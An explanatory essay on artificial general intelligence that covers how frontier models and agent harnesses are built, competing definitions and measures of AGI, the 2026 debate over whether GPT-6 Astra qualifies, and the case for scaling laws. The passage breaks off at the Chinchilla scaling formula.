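# Artificial general intelligence through scaling and integration

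## What artificial general intelligence is and how today's systems are built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches human ability across most kinds of cognitive work, from translating a letter to running a research project. Researchers disagree about exactly where the threshold lies. Ten years ago, most of them thought AGI was a distant goal. Many of the largest AI organisations now hope to reach it within the next decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind study by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues.

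Most current work toward AGI rests on two ideas, scaling and integration. Scaling means using more data, larger models and more compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Integration means connecting models to tools, memory stores and one another to form one system. The central debate about AGI today is whether scaling and integration are enough to achieve it.

### Narrow and general AI

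In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue was an example of narrow AI, because it could play chess but could not play draughts or read a contract. By contrast, the first large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it word by word, were barely articulate but could give some sort of answer to almost any request.

Breadth and strength are separate measures. Musser's September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. People often confuse the two. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that many who talk of AGI really mean superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans, even large groups of experts, in nearly every domain) or consciousness.

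The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, feared that fully automated weapons production would let rival states build up their forces so fast that each would feel pressed to move first. He defined advanced AGI as systems that equal or exceed the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do the work of a human mind in practically any part of industry or war. They did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as they could take a person's place in tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle.

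The paper did not make the term popular. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on human-level AI with the provisional title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not especially like the name, but the alternative, "strong AI", already had a meaning in philosophy and implied that everyone else's systems were weak, which seemed an unfair description of Deep Blue. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He concedes that "general" is also problematic, because every real system is better at some problems than at others.

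### How developers make a model

Suppose a heat pump manufacturer is considering entering the Polish market and wants a report covering the market's size, the competitors and their prices, the available subsidies and a five-year forecast, all in the company's own template. A frontier system, meaning one of the most capable of its time, can take on that job. Each stage of building the system contributes something different to the result.

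The first stage is pretraining. A model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (its weights) that turn an input into an output through a long chain of simple calculations. Developers feed it text in small pieces, or tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every point the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program looks up the token that really came next, takes the probability *p* that the network had given it, and computes an error, −ln *p*. If the network gave the right token a probability of one half, the error is about 0.7; if it gave one in a hundred, about 4.6. The program then nudges the weights in the direction that makes the error smaller, and does so again over trillions of tokens. (The "scaling laws" on which much of the confidence in scaling rests are formulas for how this error falls as models, data and compute grow.)

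Developers rarely publish exactly how much data they use, but European law now requires them to give ranges. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model, released on 3 September 2026, was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. These are the highest ranges on the form, so the true figures could be many times larger. The text came from the public web, partners, people OpenAI engaged to write it, and OpenAI's own earlier models.

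Training a language model to predict words tends to build something like knowledge into its weights, because information about the world reduces its prediction errors. If a sentence begins "Heat-pump sales fell that year because", grammar narrows the possible continuations a little, but information about gas prices and subsidy schemes narrows them much more. In his interview with Musser, Agüera y Arcas goes further and suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it opens the way to broad ability in general. Evidence from humans does not obviously support him, since people who lose their speech through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. He replies that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning.

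A model that has only been pretrained could produce text that looked like the Polish report, with the right headings and tone. Its figures might be sound or invented, because pretraining rewards only plausible continuation. The text could not contain anything about events after the model's training data ended.

Reinforcement learning, the second stage, is training by trial and reward. Developers have the model attempt a task many times, grade each attempt, and adjust the weights to make the steps in the better attempts more probable. For mathematics or code, the grader can be a program that checks the answer or runs the software. For less clearly defined work, it may be another model that compares the result with a list of criteria. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its models learn through this training to produce a long internal chain of thought before they answer,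 in which they try different strategies and correct mistakes. On the heat-pump report, the model would show an analyst's working habits, such as breaking the job into parts, checking that market shares add up to 100 per cent, and going back to the sources when two sales figures conflict.

The method's weak point is the grader. A program can check a sum immediately, but nobody can check a five-year forecast against the facts until the five years have passed. Developers partly make up for this with human expertise. OpenAI, for example, says it worked with experienced professionals to create training data that represent real office work.

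Once training is over, a model's weights normally stay fixed, but test-time compute, the computation that goes into each answer, can still vary. The programmer Simon Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. In Willison (2026), *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, the drawing cost 11.55 cents when he ran OpenAI's November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at its "high" effort setting and 88.71 cents at the maximum. At the model's price of $40 per million output tokens, that is roughly 2,900 tokens against 22,000. Some of the difference comes from a more detailed picture, with layered feathers and a red scarf, but both runs used the same model.

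For the report, a model on a higher setting could make a second estimate of the market's size, based on the number of homes due for renovation instead of installers' sales, and look for the reason if the two estimates disagree. Another way to use the compute is to run many attempts in parallel and keep the best, which works only if there is a reliable way to tell which one is best.

### From a model to a working system

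The model described so far can only take in material and produce text. It cannot open this month's Polish sales statistics or save a spreadsheet. For that it needs a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

A harness runs a model in a loop. It sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model outputs either a finished answer or a short text in a fixed format that names a tool and what to do with it, such as a web search for current subsidy rates. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the model's input and calls the model again. A system that pursues a goal this way over many steps is an agent. The tools can include ordinary software, which GPT-6 Astra can operate through the screen. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists filling in online forms, updating customer records and analysing data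 among the model's uses.

Memory is harder, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long job overflows it. Models have usually dealt with this by summarising the work so far and continuing from the summary, which risks losing a detail that matters later. With Astra, OpenAI introduced another method in Codex, its coding agent. The model keeps running notes from one window to the next, and the earlier windows remain searchable. If the agent rejected a price survey on the first day because it left out installation costs, an agent with only a summary might well return to that survey on the third day. Notes and a searchable record make that less likely. This is closer to record-keeping than to learning, however, because the model's weights do not change, and the next client's report starts from the same model.

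The last component is other agents. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, says in *Claude Fable* that its June 2026 model, run inside a harness, can work for days, plan in stages, delegate to sub-agents and check its own work. One sub-agent might research each competitor in Poland while another recalculates every table. *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？* (余, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic's engineers had the later Claude Fable 5.2 design an operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 sub-agents for eight days, and the operating system started up on a laptop.

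The heat-pump report also shows how scaling and integration differ. If the finished document gives the wrong subsidy rate because the agent misread the current regulation, a model with more training or more test-time compute might have got it right. If the regulation came out after the training data ended and the agent couldn't look it up, a larger model trained on the same data wouldn't help, but a search tool would. Integration can also introduce errors, because one sub-agent's wrong figure can spread to every later chapter.

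In practice, scaling and integration overlap. Developers increasingly train models in the settings where they will work, and OpenAI credits Astra's office skills partly to targeted training for professional environments. Scaling comes from both hardware and algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that over the past decade, the amount of computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. Together, these give a little over elevenfold annual growth in "effective compute", or compute adjusted for better algorithms. The researchers round this down to tenfold and warn that each factor is uncertain.

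### What the strongest models could do in December 2026

By December 2026 the strongest models were doing work that would have taken specialists weeks or years. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that before release the new model solved two open problems in black hole physics, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and in 30 hours turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Genewein and colleagues list further results from across the field, including a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an external force, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft repairs. According to Anthropic figures that 余 cites, Claude writes more than 90 per cent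 of the changes to the company's core code. But the models' abilities are uneven, a pattern researchers call a jagged profile. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics test but 40.9 per cent on OpenAI's internal data science tasks, which are much closer to the work of preparing a market report.

### Three questions in dispute

It is unclear whether more scaling and integration will close such gaps. Genewein and colleagues think effective compute could grow another thousandfold by the end of the decade, but that present methods could reach their natural limits by about the same time. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, doubts the whole approach. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. If he is right, models that must train on most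 of the internet lack something that making them larger will not provide.

People also disagree about what would count as success, and this explains much of their disagreement about whether AGI has arrived. OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was close with Astra. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had said in 2023 that it was already here, because much weaker models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. After using Astra, Goertzel told Musser that it only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

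People disagree about how much AGI would change. Some expect an upheaval on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology", which Genewein and colleagues take to mean that its effects would be profound but no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone, and slow enough for societies to adapt. The answer depends partly on how AGI is defined. A system could pass an easy test for AGI and change little, and one that failed a strict test might still take over most of what the heat-pump company's analysts do.

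## What the rival definitions of AGI measure

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on the model as the arrival of AGI. Axios reported in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that he ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI ("I do think we're there," as quoted in the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026), but that users could decide whether Astra met their own definition. Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns the same day.

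The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, since Huang's post credited Astra's success to training on 100,000 Nvidia chips. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer in 2025 that AGI was "not a super-useful term", according to Fortune (2025). In the week of the launch, Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported that he had recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term".

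Huang had declared AGI before, using a different test. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang thought it was already possible, and noted that Fridman had not required the company to keep that value forever. Fortune (2026) observed that few AI researchers would accept that test, because building one successful company may not require the full range of human abilities. By an earnings call for the quarter ending in August, Huang was calling the AGI milestone senseless, according to TechSpot. Neither he nor Brockman defined AGI in September, so nobody could check their claims without first choosing a definition.

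### Economic work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition measures the share of paid work that a system could do better than people. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd takes the definition to mean that an employer would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job.

This definition is attractive because it concerns what AI would do to people's livelihoods. A job also tests many abilities at once. An analyst who writes a market report has to find the data, notice what is missing, meet the deadline and avoid embarrassing the client. A system that fails at any of these will lose the work, however well it does in examinations.

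Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, objects to defining AGI by economically valuable work. She told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, and that the definition leaves out care, ethical judgement and democratic reasoning. If wages for home carers doubled, care would make up a larger share of economically valuable work, and an AI that could not do it would be further from AGI even though the AI had not changed. OpenAI has also described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which avoids the problem of wages, but Johnson asks which humans it means, smarter at what, and with which tools.

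OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once considered defining AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) mention these reports in *A Definition of AGI* and object that money is a poor sign of generality. The iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent, and a very good narrow AI product might reach $100 billion in profit.

Whether Astra meets the charter's definition depends partly on whether "work" includes physical work. If it does, a system that acts only through a computer cannot do a large part of the economy's work. On computer work, the evidence is mixed. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, another test of agents. These scores do not measure how much of the economy's work Astra can do, and comparing Astra with people would require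 human scores on the same tasks. Still, an employer who saw these scores would probably not hand most jobs over to Astra entirely.

### Levels of performance and breadth

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for AGI instead of a single threshold. They judge what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, they first ask whether a system is narrow or general, then place its performance on one of six levels: no AI, emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. Todd explains that a competent AGI matches the median skilled person over a wide range of non-physical tasks, an expert AGI reaches the 90th percentile, and a system at the top level outperforms everyone.

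A scale like this suits a technology that improves gradually, and it measures breadth separately from strength. Todd concedes that any line on the scale is arbitrary in principle, but argues that the human level is the natural place to draw one. An AI with a narrower range than a person remains a tool that makes people more productive, while one that could do almost everything a person can would be more like an addition to the workforce.

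The scheme's weakness is that Morris and her colleagues specified neither the tasks to test nor how many a system must master to count as general. The choice of which humans to compare it with matters just as much. Genewein and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind, use "AGI" for a system that performs at roughly the level of the median person today on most cognitive tasks, and they equate this with Morris's "competent" level. But the median person's abilities can differ greatly from those of the median skilled person. Most adults could not draft a commercial lease, so an AI could match the median adult with almost no knowledge of property law, but it would have to draft leases as well as an average property lawyer to match the median skilled person. Genewein and colleagues add that people become more capable as their tools and education improve, so any human standard changes over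 time unless researchers tie it to a specific date.

Some months before Astra, Todd placed the best systems at "emerging". They could do several hours of coding at an expert's level, but were worse than almost all humans at running projects for more than a couple of days, navigating websites, dealing with people trying to cheat them, and learning from experience. Astra has weakened at least one of these grounds because it can operate software through the screen, which Brockman singled out as its most important advance. After the launch, Forrester concluded that AGI had arrived but was "just barely competent". Without an agreed list of tasks, evidence like Todd's can support either "emerging" or "competent".

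In March 2026 another Google DeepMind team tried to supply what was missing. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

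In their procedure, evaluators give a system many tasks for each faculty, keeping the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. They then give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people the system beats in each faculty and report all ten percentages as a profile. A system below the median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny even for a system at the 99th percentile in all ten, because no practical sample contains the full range of human ability.

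The profile gives a developer more to act on than a single verdict would, and its human comparison is much better defined than "human level" is in most public argument. But nobody can yet complete the profile, so Astra cannot be placed on this measure. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they illustrate the method with three invented systems. They also acknowledge that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance in real work.

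Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because people will use it in that form and developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together. But if a system can search the web during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory for history. They suggest giving the human participants the same tools, which makes the comparison fairer but does not show how much the system itself remembers.

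### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They base their tests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of mental test data and that underlies most modern intelligence tests. They took ten broad abilities from the theory, gave each a maximum of 10 points, and set a total score of 100 as AGI. The paper's more than thirty co-authors include Marcus and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

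Many of the tasks are easy for people. One reasoning question is whether a shopper carrying a sealed can of crisps to the till is likely to know that the crisps have gone mouldy. One memory task is to describe the main conflict in a film that the user showed the system the previous weekend. To test for invented facts, an evaluator might ask about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place. Two OpenAI models scored as follows, in points out of 10.

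| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 improved most in mathematics, reasoning and hearing, but did not improve at storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this weakness as perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI, because a system that cannot keep what it learns must start over with every conversation.

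This approach is persuasive because anyone can see what a point stands for and repeat the test. The researchers describe tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, so evaluators can reword the questions and catch a model that has merely trained on the answers. Evaluators can also trace a low score to a specific gap in the model's abilities.

It is less clear that a theory of human minds suits machines. Psychologists derived these ten abilities from how scores vary among people, and an AI may be strong and weak in combinations that no person shows. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the abilities equally is also a choice. They give speed at simple tasks, such as drawing circles with a mouse, as many points as all of mathematics. Their examples are in English and assume a particular culture, and they deliberately exclude physical skill.

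Hendrycks and colleagues have published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 but not for Astra. Astra's mathematical results suggest that it would keep full marks in mathematics, and its work with software suggests some gain in vision. Memory is harder to predict. Hendrycks and colleagues describe long context windows and search tools as "capability contortions", meaning that developers use a system's strengths to cover for a weakness. Astra's running notes and searchable record, which OpenAI introduced in its coding agent, look like an example. Brockman, by contrast, says in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that whether memories sit in a model's weights or in a "scratchpad" is a detail, and that what matters is whether the system learns from its user and adapts.

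### When an average misleads

A total score can hide a severe weakness. A system might score 100 in eight domains and 0 in the other two, such as reasoning and memory. Its arithmetic mean, the sum divided by ten, would be 80. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of all ten scores, would be 0 because a single zero makes the product zero. The results differ because strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another much more under the arithmetic mean than under the geometric mean.

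Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, builds a measure on this difference. He argues that intelligence is general only if it is adequate in every essential domain, as an engine with a broken fuel pump will not run however good its pistons are. His formula, in its basic form, is

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

Here n is the number of domains, s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. With p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and with p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. For the imaginary system at p = 0.5, the square roots of the scores are eight tens and two zeros. Their average is 8, which is then squared to give 64. The system therefore scores 80 at p = 1, 64 at p = 0.5, and 0 as p approaches 0. Fourati averages M(p) over the whole range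 from −1 to 1.

On his measure, applied to the ten domain scores of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 scores 24 per cent. That is still a large improvement, but GPT-5 no longer appears to be more than halfway to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that a system could score 90 per cent and still have a kind of amnesia, and they advised readers to look at all ten scores.

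The stricter measure, the geometric mean, is very sensitive to a score at or near zero. GPT-5 scores 0 for storing memories, so its unadjusted geometric mean is also 0. If that score alone rose to 30 out of 100, the arithmetic mean would go from 57 to 60, and the geometric mean from 0 to about 54. It seems odd that a modest improvement in one ability should move a system more than halfway to general intelligence. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula from breaking down, and so reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5. That result depends on the number he picked. With one zero among ten scores, a number ten times smaller would lower the geometric mean by about a fifth.

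Fourati offers some support for his measure from ARC-AGI-2, a difficult outside test of abstract reasoning. Versions of GPT-5 scored 10 to 18 per cent on it, which is closer to the model's 24 per cent on his measure than to its arithmetic mean. This is weak evidence, because the two percentages measure different things and need not agree. The better argument for his measure is the practical one that some abilities cannot make up for a lack of others, as when an assistant improves at calculus but remains unreliable because it forgets every instruction overnight.

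### Efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet, the computer scientist who devised the ARC tests, has argued since 2019 that intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than by the skills it already has, because developers can produce skill at almost any task with enough training data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

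This deals with a problem that Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, sees in giving machines exams designed for people, such as the bar exam. A machine can get a high mark because it has absorbed the answers, even if it can't learn flexibly, and it may not be able to do what a person with the same mark could do.

The current test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out what the goal is, form an idea of the rules and plan a route to the end. The foundation had about 500 members of the public play, and recorded the median number of actions that successful players needed on each level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96 per cent of levels, and on average about half as many. It kept track of each game in a compact notation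 that it made up as it went along. The foundation had expected efficiency in actions to remain a dividing line between people and machines, and it says plainly that Astra has crossed it. (Astra's overall score was 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the software around the model.)

The foundation nevertheless does not call Astra AGI. When it launched the test, it said a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, also says the test covers only a very specific part of AGI, namely fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency. He doubts there will ever be a single test for the whole.

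Chollet's definition is also stricter or looser depending on whether "as efficiently" refers to moves, money or prior experience. Measured in moves, Astra learned the games more efficiently than people, though the games are only one kind of task. The nearly perfect run cost about $19,000, while the foundation paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra's prior experience includes its training text, which is far more than anyone could read in a lifetime.

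### A formula for intelligence in general

All these definitions use people as the standard. In 2007 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed one that does not. They described intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

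The agent, π, may be a person, an animal or a program, and Υ(π) is its intelligence. An environment, μ, is anything the agent can act in and receive rewards from, such as a maze, a game of poker or a stock market. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

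The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit of complexity, so simple environments count for more, and the total stays finite although there are infinitely many environments. For example, if one environment needs a 3-bit program and another needs a 5-bit program, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns the full reward in only the simpler one adds 0.125 to its score, while an agent that earns it in only the other adds about 0.031. The formula captures generality because a high total requires success in almost every environment.

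Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, value the measure because it covers many informal ideas of intelligence and has no ceiling at the human level. It places everything on one continuum, from the simplest program to AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition gets the highest possible score. That makes it useful for thinking about machines far more capable than people.

However, nobody can calculate the score, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. AIXI itself is also impossible to compute. The weights depend on the programming language used to measure description length, and most of the environments in E interest no one. Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the set to tasks of present and future human interest, but a strict limit would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees. They also point out that the formula applies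 to a system that learns as it goes. The proper comparison with AIXI would be the procedure that trains a model like Astra, judged over a lifetime of learning, not the finished model.

The measure provides neither a score nor a pass mark for Astra. Genewein and colleagues use it only as a guide to what "more general" means, and when they need a threshold for AGI, they return to the median human. Other researchers have tried to make the idea practical. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, for example, designed a test that automatically generates interactive environments and adjusts to agents of any ability or speed.

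### Objections to any threshold

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the search for a threshold is misguided. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she told Scientific American, well before Astra. Different problems need different abilities, and those abilities can conflict. Young children's minds are flexible and change fast, which makes them quick to learn but poor at long-term planning. If Gopnik is right, "AGI" is just "a very good marketing slogan", and no machine could be best at everything.

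Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, also doubts the tests. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which many psychologists attribute to a single underlying factor. Lupyan argues that such tests reflect what a culture values at the time. Today's schoolchildren learn calculus and programming, which almost no one could learn a few centuries ago, but they are not necessarily more intelligent than their ancestors, who focused on growing food. Researchers can use data to answer the separate question of whether AI systems' scores on different tests rise together.

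Altman and Brockman also decline to set a threshold, but for a different reason, since they do not deny that a general machine is possible. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a definite moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". Asked at the launch whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler repeats this remark with some impatience and objects that OpenAI itself did a great deal to load the term with meaning.

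Todd shares some of this frustration and would rather people named the ability they had in mind. An AI might take over all of a company's coding, do AI research unaided, or do most remote jobs at a skilled worker's price. These milestones have different consequences, and the first two could arrive well before the third. But Todd wants to keep the human threshold. He argues that calling present systems AGI leads people to conclude that AGI has changed little, and leaves them unprepared when something much more capable arrives.

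Gopnik's argument is strongest against the idea of a single quantity called intelligence. It is weaker against definitions that require only a list of abilities, such as the profile Burnell and colleagues propose. Even if fast learning and steady planning conflict within one brain, a developer might build a system from parts that specialise in each.

### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, compared Astra's public results with the tests that researchers had proposed. It noted that the field has no generally accepted empirical test. Turing's Imitation Game requires a machine to converse like a person. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must produce something that its designers cannot explain from how they built it. The Coffee Test, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires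 a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The society also included a list of ten tasks from Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would take success in at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Forrester complains that several of these tasks require something closer to superintelligence.

For the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, the society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. It found direct evidence about Astra in reasoning, computer use, software engineering, science and professional work, but noted that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some other proposed dimensions. Where there was direct evidence, Astra's scores ranged from nearly perfect in research-level mathematics to below 50% on AutomationBench.

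The society also raised the question of how to credit OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow, which the company announced within days of the AGI claims. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra then converted it into a form that a computer could check. Someone judging whether OpenAI possesses AGI might count both achievements, but only the conversion can count towards whether Astra is AGI.

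Information Age's two critics were both unconvinced that Astra is AGI, but for different reasons. Walsh said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. Johnson does not think the public evidence shows that Astra is AGI, because no definition or measurement is stable enough to judge it by. In her view, a high benchmark score shows strong performance on that benchmark, but cannot by itself show that a system has entered a fundamentally different category of intelligence.

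### Disagreements about facts and about measures

Giving Astra and some eight-year-olds the same simple tasks could settle Walsh's bet, but Walsh and Huang could agree on every result and still disagree about what counts as AGI. A win for Walsh would refute Huang only if Huang also meant *all* human abilities. Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, a system needs to reach the median human's level on *most* cognitive tasks, and it could do so while failing a few that children find easy.

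Several other open questions are factual, and better testing would narrow the dispute over them. Evaluators could find out how Astra scores on the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues, what percentage of adults it beats in planning or social understanding once good tests exist, and in how many occupations employers would choose it over a person at the same price. None of the September claims came with such results.

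Anyone defining AGI has to decide whether excellent mathematics can make up for poor memory, whether to compare a machine with the average adult or the average professional, and whether to include physical work. Those choices depend on what the person wants the term for. A government planning for unemployment has good reason to care about the share of jobs a system can do, and may not mind whether it learns like a human. A scientist trying to find out what present methods lack will learn more from a profile of cognitive abilities or a test of learning efficiency.

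Some disputes involve both a question of fact and a choice about what to count. Suppose evaluators showed Astra a film one weekend and asked about its plot the next, letting it use its notes and searchable records. Whether it answered correctly would be a question of fact. If it did, Brockman would count that as memory, while Hendrycks and colleagues would have to choose between awarding the points and calling it another contortion.

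## The case that scaling alone will produce general intelligence

The simplest proposal for reaching AGI, under any definition, is to keep scaling. Its supporters reason that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers scale it up, and that predicting very varied data well requires general skills. Reinforcement learning and test-time compute give developers more things to scale, and the supply of compute is growing fast. Supporters therefore expect general ability to follow without anyone first working out how intelligence works.

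### The bitter lesson

The historical argument comes from Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching through huge numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had been trying to program human understanding of chess. Methods that relied on computation also prevailed in Go about 20 years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical programs that did far more calculation beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

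Sutton argues that building human knowledge into a program brings quick gains that then level off, while programs that rely on search or learning keep improving as computation gets cheaper. A typical research project is too short for anyone to notice this, so researchers keep making the same mistake.

This history is a good reason to prefer some methods to others, but it does not show how far any method will go. Deep Blue won through computation but was still a narrow system. Genewein and colleagues add that brute-force search fails on almost all realistic problems, including chess, even with more compute, and that breakthroughs came from more efficient search. Sutton himself is now sceptical of language models.

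### Error falls predictably with scale

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and measured the average error in predicting the next token. The error followed a power law, which means that every tenfold increase in compute cut it by the same proportion. The exponent for compute was 0.050, so ten times the compute cut the error by about 11 per cent (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). The network's internal shape barely affected the error. They saw no sign of the curve flattening, although they noted that it must do so before the error reaches zero.

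Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a fuller formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the prediction error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from its limited training data. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The two terms make up the reducible error, which scaling can remove. The original fit gave E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849.

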